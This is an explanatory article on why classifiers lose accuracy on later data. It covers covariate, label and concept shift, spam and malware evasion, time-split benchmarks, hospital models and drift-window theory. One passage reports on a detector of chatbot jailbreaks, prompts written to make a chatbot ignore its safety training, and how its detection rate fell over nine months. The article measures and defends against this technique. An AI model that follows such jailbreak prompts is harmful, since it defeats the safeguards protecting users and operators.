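# Classifiers on future data: why performance decays over time and whether adversarial training slows the decay

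## What it means for a classifier to lose accuracy over time

A classifier is a computer program that assigns each input to one of a few classes, such as labeling an email as spam or legitimate, or a phone app as malware or harmless. Engineers usually build one by gathering examples whose correct labels they know and running a training procedure that adjusts the program until its output matches most of those labels. The program then runs on inputs that did not exist during training, and it usually makes more mistakes on them as the months pass, because circumstances have changed or because someone trying to evade the classifier has changed tactics. Security researchers have developed training methods that prepare a classifier for hostile changes to its inputs, and those methods might also slow the loss of accuracy.

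Suppose an email provider trains a spam filter on January's mail and uses it unchanged until December. The filter classifies each message by its words, using weights learned in January. A word that appeared mostly in spam that month counts towards classifying a message as spam.

Statisticians describe the mail of a period by a distribution, which gives the probability of every combination of message and label. The provider's January examples come from the training distribution, and the messages the filter later judges come from the test distribution. In *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems* (2012), Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer note that most learning algorithms rely on the assumption that the two distributions are identical, then turn to cases where they differ. If they were identical, the provider could keep a tenth of January's messages out of training, measure the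 filter's error rate on them, and expect about the same rate in December.

A random split of the data hides the failure of this assumption. Suppose the provider shuffles a full year of labelled mail, trains on nine tenths of it and tests on the rest. (Ten-fold cross-validation repeats this ten times, so that every message is used once for testing.) A spam campaign that began in October consists of thousands of near-identical messages, and the shuffle puts some of them in the training set and others in the test set. The filter classifies the test copies correctly because it was trained on messages almost identical to them. A filter trained in January would not have had that advantage. A time split removes the advantage by making every training example older than every test example.

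Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024), in *TESSERACT*, measured how much scores drop when the test apps are newer than the training apps, using 259,230 Android apps from 2014 to 2018, about a tenth of them malware. Under ten-fold cross-validation, Drebin, a well-known malware detector that uses features such as the permissions an app requests, reached an F-measure of 0.85 (a score from 0 to 1 that is lowered by both missed malware and false alarms). When trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from the next four years, it reached 0.47. A neural network with the same inputs dropped from 0.84 to 0.36. Kan and colleagues attribute the inflated cross-validation scores to malware families. Shuffling the apps leaves at least one member of nearly every family in the training set, whereas in real use new families are unknown. Part of the gap may also come from the amount of training data, since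 cross-validation trains on nine tenths of five years of data and the time split trains on a single year.

### What changes in the mail

Temporal drift is any change over time in the distribution of inputs, the distribution of labels, or the relation between inputs and labels. Researchers long used conflicting names for its types. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) collected the incompatible definitions and proposed a common set in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*.

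In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes, but the probability that a given input belongs to a given class stays the same. For example, the provider might take on a hospital as a customer in spring, so that messages about dosages and appointments, rare in January, now arrive by the hundred. A message with a given wording is still spam as often as before. The filter may still do worse, because it had few such messages to learn from in January, and its errors on them now affect much more of the mail.

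In label shift, which Moreno-Torres and colleagues call prior probability shift, the proportions of the classes change, but spam and legitimate mail each look the same as before. In *"In vivo" spam filtering*, Fawcett (2003) built a composite mailbox from another person's 2002 spam archive and his own legitimate mail, and estimated that the weekly share of spam ranged from 67 to 99 per cent. In a third person's real mailbox, the daily share ranged from 32 to 90 per cent over a single month. If a message's words are equally common in spam and in legitimate mail, the chance that it is spam equals the share of spam that week, which could be two in three one week and close to 100 per cent another. So label shift also changes the best answer for some inputs.

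Concept shift is a change in the label that a given input should receive, beyond what the new proportions account for. Fawcett gives the example of the "Nigerian money" scam, in which a stranger asks for help moving a fortune out of a Nigerian bank. Before the scam spread, words such as *nigeria* and *assistance* were not strong signs of spam. In the 2002 archive, the scam's vocabulary surges in the eighteenth week of the year, so a filter trained in January could not have learned from the surge.

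Moreno-Torres and colleagues define concept shift more narrowly. The relation between inputs and labels must change while the distribution of inputs stays the same, if the inputs determine the class, or while the class proportions stay the same, if the class determines the inputs. They set aside cases where both change at once as currently impossible to solve. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) states that no learning method can be robust to arbitrary changes in the relation between inputs and labels. This limit also applies to adversarial training. A method applied in January can help in December only if the change has some regularity already contained in January's data or the designer's assumptions.

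The types are also hard to tell apart when new inputs appear. If no message in January contained *v.ia.g.ra*, for example, there is no January label to compare with the December one. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the usual measure of concept shift is ill-defined in this situation and proposes a replacement.

### Drift that answers the filter

Covariate, label and concept shift describe what changes, but the cause of the change may matter more for how useful adversarial training is.

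Natural drift comes from changes that would happen even without the classifier. Spam, for example, changes at Christmas or when a news story gives sellers a new product. In April 2003, spam advertising decks of cards showing "Iraq's Most Wanted" filled mailboxes for a while, and afterwards few of the words peculiar to that campaign kept much predictive value. Adversarial drift comes from people who change their behaviour to evade the classifier, and Fawcett describes this in spam too. Early spam had subject lines like "MAKE MONEY FAST!", which mail programs could easily block. When filters began to scan the body of the message for words like *viagra*, spammers broke the words up with stray punctuation and invisible formatting codes. To evade filters that weigh all the words of a message, they added ordinary English words. Moreno-Torres and colleagues point out that an adversary can cause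 any of the shifts.

Some drift may not be adversarial even when a classifier has an opponent. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) gives two reasons why attackers modify malware, to add or change functions and to evade detection. Only evasion is a response to the detector. People can also respond to a classifier without malice. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes a hypothetical school that selects students partly by the number of books in their parents' home, which correlates well with success. Parents who learn of the rule can buy an attic full of unread books, and the correlation is then no longer useful.

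The two causes are hard to separate from the data alone. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) calls drift "performative" if a model's own predictions induce it and "intrinsic" otherwise. Ordinary drift detectors cannot distinguish the two, and both can occur together. The paper proposes an experiment in which the live system temporarily replaces the model's predictions with a fixed checkerboard pattern, then swaps the pattern. A statistical test checks whether inputs have become more or less frequent where the predictions favoured them. This worked on simulated and partly simulated data, with false detections in up to a fifth of runs. An email provider would be reluctant to give arbitrary verdicts, and an archive of old mail contains no such experiment, so a study that relies on an archive can seldom establish how much of the drift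 was a reaction to filters.

In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) argued that the distinction matters for method. They said that existing learning algorithms for drifting data let the process that generates the data change over time, but did not let the change depend on the classifier itself. A provider who retrains a spam filter every month with such an algorithm treats new spam only as something to keep up with. Yet spammers probe the new filter and adapt to it, so each retraining helps to cause the next change. Dalvi and colleagues therefore modelled the situation as a game. The spammer is penalised for every alteration and rewarded when a message gets through, and the filter's designer works out in advance which successful alteration carries the smallest penalty.

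They tried this on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. A naive Bayes filter, which combines the evidence from each word as though the words were independent, missed 94 of the unmodified spam messages. When a simulated spammer added up to 20 innocent-looking words to each message, the filter missed all 481. A version designed to account for the additions missed 93. Over many rounds, the spammer's tactics repeated in a cycle. The filter began to treat the added words as signs of spam, so the spammer dropped them. After retraining, the filter treated them as innocent again, and the spammer went back to using them.

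A change in the data that depends on the classifier can ruin its accuracy, though a designer who foresees the change can repair the classifier. The experiment provides little evidence about how the filters would perform on later mail. Ten-fold cross-validation drew the test messages from the same collection as the training messages, and the simulated spammer followed the strategy the filter was designed to counter. The paper's closest test of natural drift had both filters, trained on the linguistics list, sort a different collection of mail. Both did only marginally worse than filters trained on that collection, so the trial gives no sign that preparing for the spammer helped with a different kind of change.

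### Counting mistakes

Judging whether a spam filter has got worse requires a score. Accuracy, the share of messages it classifies correctly, is a poor one because losing a legitimate email usually harms the user far more than receiving one more advertisement.

Suppose that 500 of 1,000 messages are spam, and that the filter marks 420 as spam, 400 of them correctly. Precision is the share of marked messages that are spam, here 400 of 420, or 95 per cent. Recall, or the true-positive rate (TPR), is the share of spam that the filter marks, here 400 of 500, or 80 per cent. The F-measure, or F1, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall (twice their product divided by their sum), here 0.87. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of legitimate messages that the filter marks as spam, here 20 of 500, or 4 per cent.

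If spam now falls to 100 messages in 1,000 and the filter treats each kind of message exactly as before, it catches 80 spam messages and wrongly marks 36 of the 900 legitimate ones as spam. Precision drops to 69 per cent and the F-measure to 0.74. Label shift alone causes both drops, because the filter is no worse at telling spam from legitimate mail.

The true positive rate (TPR) at a fixed false positive rate (FPR) does not have this weakness. Most spam filters give each message a score and mark those above a threshold as spam. The tester sets the threshold so that a chosen share of legitimate messages, say 1 per cent, is marked as spam, and reports how much of the spam the filter then catches. (A 2003 data-mining contest set the same 1 per cent limit, though Fawcett remarks that the organisers never justified it.) The measure's weakness is that a threshold that gives a 1 per cent FPR on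 January's mail may not give the same rate on December's.

### Training for the worst case and working on real mail

Standard training tries to minimize a classifier's average loss on the training examples plus a penalty for complexity. Loss is a number that grows with the size of the error. The penalty discourages the filter from relying on coincidences in January's mail, such as a rare word that happened to appear in a single spam message.

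For each training message, adversarial training looks for the alteration within set limits that most raises the classifier's loss, then adjusts the classifier to do well on the altered message. The alterations within those limits are the perturbation set. The set might allow up to 20 added words or, in an early method that Brückner and colleagues describe, all values inside a box around each training example. A prediction game is a related model of learning in which a learner picks a classifier and an opponent alters the data, each with its own objective. The objectives need not be exact opposites. For example, a fraudster who wants profit has no interest in making the provider's filter as bad as possible. Brückner and colleagues warn that a learner who assumes a worst-case opponent is often too pessimistic.

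In all these methods, the altered messages are still messages from January. Brückner and colleagues write that the transformed sample "must not be mistaken for test data". It reflects a guess, made in January, about how later mail will differ.

A filter is adversarially robust if it correctly classifies inputs that someone has altered to defeat it, provided the alterations are within the perturbation set. Performing well on future data is a different property, which means correctly sorting December's mail as it arrives, including real spammers' evasions but without further changes by a researcher. The question is whether adversarial training on January's mail also leads to better performance on future data than standard training on the same mail, and how it compares with repeating standard training on newer mail.

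Adversarial training could plausibly slow the decay. If spammers in December alter their messages roughly as the training procedure did in January, the filter has in effect already been trained on their mail. But adding words to old messages doesn't reproduce a new scam or mail from a new customer, and a filter that gives little weight to easily faked words loses evidence that would have helped it classify unaltered messages. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) describes earlier work as having tackled drift and evasion only in isolation. *REPLICANT* (2026) measured robustness to both in malware detectors over three years and found the two properties "largely orthogonal", with adversarial training giving only minor help against drift.

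The answer may also differ for level (how well a model performs in a given period) and slope (how fast its performance falls from one period to the next). An adversarially trained filter could beat the standard one every month but decline at the same rate, or it could start lower and decline more slowly. A yearly average such as the area under time (AUT) can be the same in both cases. The provider might welcome either a higher level or a gentler slope, but only a gentler slope means that the training has slowed the decay.

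## How fast performance has fallen in dated data

*Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) used time splits to measure how much worse standard models perform on later data in six tasks, none of which involves an attacker. In four of the tasks, models classify the students in American high-school yearbook photos as male or female, identify the land use in a satellite image (62 kinds), choose the topic of a news headline, or choose the subject category of a research preprint from its title (172 categories). The other two use a hospital patient's diagnosis and treatment codes, one to predict whether the patient will return within 15 days and the other to predict whether the patient will die in hospital.

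Yao and colleagues measured the starting score on a tenth of the examples from each training period, or a fifth for the hospital records, which they held back from training. The later score is an average over the test periods. Five of the six scores are accuracy in per cent. The score for deaths in hospital is AUC (also called AUROC), the chance that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, which is 50 per cent for a model that guesses.

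| Task | Years of data | Training years | Later years | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook photos | 1930–2013 | 97.99 | 79.50 | 18.49 |
| Satellite images | 2002–2017 | 58.07 | 54.07 | 4.00 |
| Return to hospital | 2008–2019 | 73.00 | 61.33 | 11.67 |
| Death in hospital (AUC) | 2008–2019 | 90.89 | 72.89 | 18.00 |
| News headlines | 2012–2018 | 79.40 | 70.42 | 8.98 |
| Preprint titles | 2007–2022 | 53.78 | 45.94 | 7.84 |

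All the figures are for standard training, which none of the dozen other methods in the benchmark beat consistently. The average loss is 11.5 points. (The paper's abstract gives an average drop of 20 per cent across two ways of testing. That is more than these six results yield, whether one counts in points or as a share of the starting score, which comes to about 15 per cent.)

The table doesn't show how common decay is, because Yao and colleagues included only datasets on which performance dropped substantially and gradually. The two largest drops are also the least certain. Across three training runs with different random seeds, the later score had a standard deviation of about 6 points for the yearbook photos and 9 points for deaths in hospital.

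Performance fell least on the satellite images, but that task also has the shortest test period. Its training data ended in 2015 and its test data cover only 2016 and 2017, whereas the yearbook model trained on photos from before 1970 and was tested on photos from the next four decades. Per year of test data, the satellite model lost about 2 points and the yearbook model about 0.4.

In *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) tested 21 neural networks on the same yearbook photos, moving the training cutoff forward through the century instead of fixing it at 1970. The best convolutional networks, which build up their output from small patches of the image, averaged about 93 per cent accuracy on the period at the cutoff and 79 per cent on later periods. A small plain network with no built-in assumptions about images fell only half as far, from 69 to 62 per cent, but was still about 17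 points less accurate on later photos.

The better networks lost that advantage as the gap between training and test years widened. Their accuracy fell fastest, until the curves crossed and every model was close to guessing. Holzinger and Colletti think that the convolutional networks rely on sharp details, mainly around the eyes, that separate the sexes well in one period but stop doing so as hairstyles, clothing and image quality change. Their evidence, a set of maps showing which pixels influence the output, is suggestive at best. In three of the four families of networks that they trained from scratch, the smallest version also decayed less than the larger versions, so size may explain part of the difference.

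### Text

On research preprints, the model of Yao and colleagues lost almost 8 points of accuracy. Holzinger and Colletti used preprints from the same archive, submitted between 2000 and 2025, and most of their models lost only about 3 points of AUC, starting from 97 to 98 per cent. They used seven subject categories, compared with 172 in the study by Yao and colleagues, and trained on abstracts as well as titles. Their classifiers were also built on a language model already trained on a large body of text, so even a classifier with an early cutoff contained some information about later vocabulary. Because the two set-ups differ so much, neither figure can be taken as the rate at which preprint classifiers decay.

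Performance on product reviews was less stable. Holzinger and Colletti had models predict the star ratings of Amazon reviews from 2014 to 2023. Recurrent networks, which process words in order, had some of the lowest squared errors at the cutoff (0.68 for the best), but their errors then rose the most, by up to 0.13. When training stopped at the earliest reviews, their errors rose by 0.24 on average.

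Guo, Hu and Yang (2023), in *Predict the Future from the Past?*, measured the drop in performance over a much shorter period, a single month. They collected 418,893 posts from 2014 to 2016 on StockTwits, a social network for investors, whose writers had marked them as bullish (expecting a price to rise) or bearish. For each month, they trained a classifier and scored it on held-back posts from that month and on posts from the next month. Their figures are averages of the one-month drops from 35 starting points.

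The average F-measure of BERT, a pretrained language model trained further on each month's posts alone, fell from 72.5 to 67.8 on a scale of 100. Most of the loss was in bearish posts, the minority class, where the score fell from 53.5 to 45.2. For bullish posts it fell only from 91.5 to 90.4. The average therefore understates the decline in the rarer class, which is often the one that matters.

Guo and colleagues also varied how much past data they trained the models on. A new BERT classifier trained on all the months so far lost only 1.2 points from the current month to the next, but its next-month score of 66.2 was lower than that of the model that had lost 4.7. Updating the previous month's classifier with the latest posts gave a score of 79.1 on the current month and 75.8 on the next, a larger drop than with the classifier trained on all the months but a much higher score. GPT-3.5, a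 larger language model that received two labelled examples and no further training, did slightly better on the next month than on the current one (67.5 against 66.4). Guo and colleagues warn that its original training text covered the same years, so it may have included the later posts.

Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured decay in a detector of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a chatbot ignore its safety training, in *JailbreaksOverTime*. They trained the detector on the first month of a collection that runs from February to December 2023. Over nine months, its detection rate fell from 99.8 to 94.5 per cent, which means its miss rate rose about 27-fold, from 0.2 to 5.5 per cent.

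### Clinical records and other tables

The choice of score matters even more for hospital models. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict from the triage nurse's records whether an emergency patient will be admitted. They used XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, and trained it on 133,814 emergency visits to an Australian hospital in 2016 and 2017. They then tested it every quarter from 2018 to 2023.

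The model's AUROC did not fall on average. It started at 0.860, averaged 0.875 over the six years, and never fell below 0.844 in any quarter. The daily bed error, the gap between predicted and actual admissions, rose from almost zero to an average of 7.4 beds and reached 13.1 in the worst quarter. Bed error can rise without a fall in AUROC because AUROC depends only on how the model ranks patients. If the model overstates everyone's chance of admission by ten percentage points, the ranking stays the same but the hospital prepares too many beds. The starting error slightly understates the model's error on new data because it comes from the training period, but the best later quarter had an error of only 0.47 beds, so most of the rise is real.

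Zhao, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay*, trained a separate model on each year's intensive-care admissions in Hong Kong's public hospitals from 2008 to 2017, then used every model to predict deaths among the patients of 2018. The 2017 model reached an AUROC of 0.878. The 2013 model did best, at 0.881, even though its data were five years old, and the 2008 model was less than 0.03 behind it, at 0.852.

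That is far less than the 18 points Yao and colleagues found for deaths in hospital. Their models used only diagnosis and treatment codes, while the Hong Kong models also used vital signs and laboratory results. It seems plausible that the link between low blood pressure and death changes more slowly than the way hospitals treat and code their patients, but neither study tested this.

Small samples make some of the most striking clinical results hard to interpret. In 2025, *Episode- and Hospital-Level Modeling of Pan-Resistant Healthcare-Associated Infections (2020–2024)* reported that the AUROC of a model for identifying drug-resistant infections fell from 0.924 in cross-validation on 2020–2023 data to 0.586 in 2024. The 2024 group had only 60 cases, and the confidence interval runs from 0.468, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.695, though even 0.695 would be a severe loss. The evidence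 of decay is weaker in *From data to decisions*, on deaths among burn patients. One model's AUC fell from 0.966 to 0.948, and the share of deaths it caught fell from 78 to 68 per cent, but the interval around the later share runs from 53 to 80 per cent, so that share may not have fallen at all.

For tabular data more generally, the drop in performance seems to depend on the type of model. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025) describes an earlier comparison of models' scores on data split by time and on shuffled data. Plain neural networks held up fairly well under the time split. Retrieval-based models, which classify a new row partly by looking up similar rows in the training data, scored markedly lower than they did on shuffled data, where they are among the strongest. A ranking of models from shuffled data may therefore not hold for later data.

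### The shapes of decay

In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) measured error at many times after training, rather than only at the start and end of a period. They tested four common types of model on 32 datasets covering the weather in Basel, waiting times in outpatient clinics, flight delays and share prices. All the models predict a number instead of a class, but the method would work for classifiers too. For each of the 128 combinations of model and dataset, they simulated 20,000 deployments. Each time, they picked a random date, trained on the year before it, measured the squared error a random number of days later, and divided this by the error at the time of training.

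They observed degradation in 91 per cent of the combinations, even though they had excluded datasets in which the quantity being predicted changed abruptly. In some combinations the error grew slowly, at most linearly, and occasionally shrank. In others it rose sharply after a long stable period. One neural network stayed accurate for about a year and then failed, while a linear model remained accurate on the same data. In other cases the median error hardly changed but the gap between good and bad outcomes widened, which would have made the model less dependable for users.

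Vela and colleagues found a 365-day cycle in the errors for flight delays and waiting times, although the original data showed no visible seasonal pattern. On the weather data, a neural network trained on only three months had a more regular error cycle with higher peaks than one trained on a full year.

Classifiers also vary in how their performance changes over time. *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026) describes a gradual decline in a BERT model trained once to classify Stack Exchange questions. The Australian hospital model performed worst in the first quarter of 2022, when the state's first major wave of COVID-19 arrived. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* cites a sepsis-warning system that issued many more alerts early in the pandemic, probably enough to disrupt care. Yao and colleagues' model was more accurate on the yearbook photos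 from 1991–1996 than on those from 1981–1986, so it partly recovered without any new training.

A single yearly rate misdescribes most of these paths. If a model's error stays flat for twelve months and doubles in the thirteenth, a test after twelve months will show no decay, while a test one month later will show an average rise of about 8 per cent a month, which matches none of the thirteen months. For a model that recovers, like the one for yearbook photos, the rate depends on whether the test ends while performance is at its lowest or after it has recovered. For a model whose performance varies with the seasons, even whether it appears to improve or decline can depend on the month of the test.

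Guo and colleagues averaged over many starting dates, which keeps the result from depending on any single date but can also make a few sharp drops look like a gradual decline. In their results, performance fell more in months when the language of the posts had changed more, so an investor who relied on the average would have been least prepared in a turbulent month.

### What a falling score leaves open

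Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Tracking Adaptation Time*, point out that a model may score lower on later data because the later examples are harder, not because the model is out of date. In that case, a newly trained model would do badly on them too. They plotted the yearbook photos by features extracted from the images, and the male and female clusters, which were well separated in 1955–1964, overlapped more and more in later decades. A two-dimensional plot is weak evidence, since it depends on the choice of features and the method used to reduce them to two dimensions. Still, the overlap is a reason to doubt that ageing explains the whole 18-point loss.

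Their remedy is to divide the old model's accuracy in a later period by the accuracy of a model trained on that period. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) made a similar comparison in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*. They trained a small language model on each year of web text, tested every model on every year, and subtracted the loss of the model trained on the test year. This difference grew smoothly with the distance between the training and test years. It grew faster when models were tested on text from after their training year than on text from before it. The subtraction cancels out each year's difficulty, so the result is good evidence of ageing, at least for predicting text.

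Without such a comparison, even the direction of a trend can mislead. Thomas and colleagues also scored two recent OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, on questions grouped by year. On later years, both models did worse at predicting which papers a scientific article cites but better at answering questions about the news. The news articles date from 2007 to 2020, long before the models came out, so ageing cannot explain the improvement. The questions may have become easier, or the training text may have covered more recent news more thoroughly.

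The unchanged model at the Australian hospital became somewhat outdated even though its score did not fall. Its AUROC averaged 0.875, above its starting point, but models that Williams and colleagues retrained every three or six months averaged about 0.89 over the same years. The retrained models also had more data to learn from, so age may not explain the whole difference.

Comparing an old model with a fresh one helps distinguish ageing of the model from harder data, but it does not identify the kind of shift. In the study of drug-resistant infections, the share of resistant cases fell from 75.7 per cent to 37.6 per cent, a large label shift. This alone could not have lowered the AUROC, which compares a random resistant case with a random non-resistant one and so does not depend on the proportion of each. Unless the drop was due to the small sample, the cases themselves must have changed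 in some way. The distribution of three inputs also shifted substantially, but it is impossible to tell from the scores whether the relationship between the inputs and resistance changed too.

Guo and colleagues came closer to measuring the cause. They estimated how strongly each word was associated with bullish or bearish posts in one month and in the next, and combined the changes into a single number. For BERT, this number had a rank correlation of 0.39 with the monthly loss. They also found that a simple classifier gave high weight to words such as *caterpillar* and *kellogg*, company names that express no sentiment and whose link with optimism can change with the share price. Such changes look like concept shift, but the number also picks up label shift, because if bearish posts became more common for any reason, almost every word would become more associated with them.

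Vela and colleagues make the bolder claim that model ageing is a separate phenomenon, which drift can trigger but cannot fully explain. They argue that models aged even on stable-looking data, and that two models could age very differently on the same data. The second observation shows that some models are more sensitive to a change than others, but it doesn't rule out a change. If inputs and targets had kept the same joint distribution, an unchanged model's expected error would have stayed the same at any age. They screened their datasets for abrupt changes in the target, but a shift in the inputs, or in how the target depends on them, could pass that screen.

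Some drift comes from changes in how data is collected, not from changes in the world. In the web text that Thomas and colleagues studied, the mix of topics changed most sharply in 2017, when the number of distinct websites also doubled in one collection and tripled in the other two. That year Common Crawl, which gathers the pages, had begun to collect from many more addresses.

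## Why error grows: the theory of changing distributions

Testing a model on timestamped data shows how much accuracy it has lost, but only after the later labels are available. Learning theorists have proved limits on how much accuracy a model can lose when its data change by a given amount.

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, studied classifiers that learn from one source of data and then work on another, such as a spam filter built from existing users' mail and handed to a new user. Their proof does not depend on what separates the two sources, so one can be January's mail and the other December's. For every filter that the training procedure could have chosen,

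error in December ≤ error in January + ½ × distance + λ.

The error in January is the filter's ordinary error rate on held-back mail from the training period.

The distance depends on how often filters disagree with each other. Two filters of the same type, such as two sets of word weights, might classify 5 per cent of messages differently in January and 12 per cent in December, a difference of 7 points. The distance is twice the largest such difference over all pairs of filters. A change that no filter of this type can detect, such as a change in the colour of the text, does not increase the distance. Measuring the distance requires no labels, because the filters are compared with each other and not with the correct answers. Ben-David and colleagues estimate it by training another classifier to tell January's messages from December's. The distance is close to zero if this classifier does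 no better than chance, and reaches its maximum of 2 if the classifier separates the months perfectly.

The last term, λ, is the January error plus the December error of the joint filter, which is the single filter of this type that makes that sum smallest. The proof has three steps. First, the provider's filter can only be wrong in December on messages where the joint filter is also wrong or where the two disagree. Second, the rate at which they disagree rises from January to December by at most half the distance. Third, they can only disagree in January on messages where one of them is wrong. The December error of the provider's filter is therefore at most its January error, plus half the distance, plus the joint filter's errors in both months, which add up to λ.

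Suppose the provider's filter misclassifies 3 per cent of January's mail, half the distance is 10 points and λ is 4 points. The filter's error in December is then at most 17 per cent. It could be far lower, because the pair of filters that sets the distance may not include the provider's filter.

Estimating λ requires labels from December, because λ includes an error rate on December's mail and the choice of joint filter also depends on those labels. Unlabelled mail is not enough, because the correct labels can change even when the messages don't. If the same messages arrived in December but every correct label had flipped, the distance would be zero but λ would be 1, since any filter that was right about a message in January would now be wrong about it. Ben-David and colleagues expect λ to be small in the cases that interest them. That is reasonable for two users who mostly agree on what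 spam is, but riskier for two dates, because λ can rise with concept shift, of which the flipped labels are an extreme case.

A small λ doesn't guarantee low error on future mail either. A filter that treats *v.ia.g.ra* as a sign of spam would have made no extra errors in January, when no message contained the word, so the word's appearance need not raise λ. But a filter that ignores the word would have done equally well on January's mail, so training could produce that one instead. The distance term covers this risk, but the provider can't compute the distance in January because December's mail doesn't exist yet. The bound can therefore explain a loss of accuracy only after it happens.

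The bound also gives the same penalty whether a classifier is trained on January and tested on December or the reverse, since neither the distance nor λ changes. But Thomas and colleagues found that their language models did worse on later text than on earlier text. The bound does not directly apply to a language model's loss, but the asymmetry seems likely to arise in classifiers too, because a classifier trained on later text has seen most of the old vocabulary, while one trained on old text has not seen words coined since.

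### How much history to use

If the provider collects some labels in December, it has to decide how much weight to give them relative to the far larger set from January. Ben-David and colleagues analysed training that minimises a weighted average of the error on new examples and the error on old ones. The best weight depends on the distance between the two distributions and on the number of examples from each. On sentiment classification, intermediate weights did better than using only the old data, using only the new data, or weighting all examples equally.

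Real mail has no single boundary between old and new. In 1992 Bartlett introduced a model in which the joint distribution of inputs and labels changes at every step by at most a small fixed amount. He measured the change with a distance that counts every difference between two distributions, including those that affect no classifier. In *New Analysis and Algorithm for Learning with Drifting Distributions* (2012), Mohri and Muñoz Medina replaced this distance with the discrepancy, which is the largest change in expected loss for any classifier of the type in use.

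Call the most that the discrepancy can grow from one example to the next D, and suppose the provider trains on the latest r examples. Two kinds of error then pull in opposite directions. With few examples, the filter picks up coincidences. This sampling error is roughly √(d/r), where d is the complexity of the filter, measured by its VC dimension (the largest number of inputs that filters of this type can label in every possible combination). With many examples, the filter learns from mail that no longer resembles today's. The oldest example is about r steps old, so this drift error is at most about D·r. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, write the total, up to constants, as

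√(d/r) + D·r.

At the best window size r, one more example reduces the sampling error by as much as it increases the drift error. The reduction is √d / (2r^1.5) and the increase is D, so r = (d / 4D²)^(1/3). For d = 100 and D = 0.0001, the best window is about 1,357 examples.

| Latest examples used | Sampling error | Drift error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 1.01 |
| 500 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
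| 1,357 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| 5,000 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.10 |

These totals are not error rates, since some exceed 1. The formula leaves out constants, and different constants would change the best window, so the proportions are more informative than the exact values. If the mail drifted eight times as fast, the best window would shrink to a quarter of its length, about 339 examples, and the smallest total would double. A filter eight times as complex would double both the best window and the smallest total.

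Without drift, the total would fall towards zero as the provider collected more mail, but drift keeps it from falling below a level proportional to the cube root of d·D, however large the archive. Mohri and Muñoz Medina credit Barve and Long with proving that no method can improve on this rate in the worst case.

The same reasoning applies to a filter that the provider trains once and never updates. After k further messages, every training example is k steps older, so the limit on the error rises by D·k. In the example, the limit rises by 0.1 for every thousand messages. The extra term does not depend on r, so no choice of window reduces it. The growth is at most linear only because the model assumes that the distribution changes little at each step. A sudden change, like the arrival of a pandemic in hospital data, would break that assumption.

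The formula depends on D, which nobody knows in practice. Mazzetto and Upfal found a way to choose the window without it. Their algorithm starts with the newest example and keeps doubling the window. Before each doubling from r to 2r examples, it checks whether any classifier's average result on the newest r differs from its average on the newest 2r by more than chance would explain. If one does, the data have drifted and the algorithm stops at r. Its error guarantee is within a constant factor of the guarantee for the best window, and when the data never drift, its caution adds almost no error. However, the constant factor is not small, and checking every classifier of a given type can be computationally hard. A follow-up, *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (Mazzetto, 2024), handles the related task of estimating how common each item in a list is when the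 list can grow, as a spammer's vocabulary does.

Yao, Tang and colleagues (2025; not the *Wild-Time* team) tested how the length of the training history affects prediction in *When the Past Misleads*. They first simulated 50 periods of data, each with 5,000 examples and 19 features. They trained logistic regression, which gives each feature a weight, on histories reaching further and further back, and always tested it on the final period. With no drift, AUC rose slightly at first and then stayed flat. When only the inputs changed, it stayed flat throughout. When the relation between inputs and labels changed, AUC held steady for a while and then declined as older periods were added. When both changed, it declined less.

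The lack of an early rise under concept shift is consistent with the trade-off, because a single period, with 5,000 examples for 19 features, already leaves little sampling error to remove. Covariate shift may have been harmless largely because the simulated labels followed a logistic formula and the classifier was a logistic regression, so weights learned on one mix of inputs were right for every other mix. Covariate shift could still harm a classifier whose form doesn't match its data.

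They then used records of 1,307,789 students who entered 23 community colleges in a southern American state between 2010 and 2021 to predict whether first-year students would return the following autumn. They tested the models on the 2021 students and extended the training data back from 2020 one year at a time. Some colleges' models improved modestly with each added year, others hardly changed, and in a third group performance rose and then fell. The trade-off allows all three patterns. If a college's data drift slowly, even the full archive may be shorter than the best training window, whereas if they drift fast, the full archive will be longer than the best window. Because the theory fits any of the three patterns, these results are not a severe test of it.

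The link to concept shift is also weaker in the colleges than in the simulation. Across all the colleges, neither covariate shift nor concept shift had a statistically significant association with AUC. Yao and colleagues then split the models by training set size and found a clear association in the largest third, where more concept shift went with lower AUC. This fits the theory, because small samples are noisy enough to hide the harm from old data, but they looked for it only after the main result was not significant. They also interpret a positive interaction between the two shifts as compounded damage. In a regression on AUC, a positive interaction would normally mean that the two partly offset each other, as they did in the simulation.

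Training on data from a long period can also hurt some people more than others. In another simulation, the relation between inputs and labels changed for one group and stayed the same for another. As older data was added to the training set, the model moved towards the stable group's pattern, so its predictions improved for that group and got worse for the other. Averaging the results over everyone would have hidden part of the harm to the second group.

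### Features that fade

The window formula reduces all drift to a single number, D, so it does not show which parts of a model go out of date. In a linear classifier, which adds up one weight per feature, we can trace the loss feature by feature.

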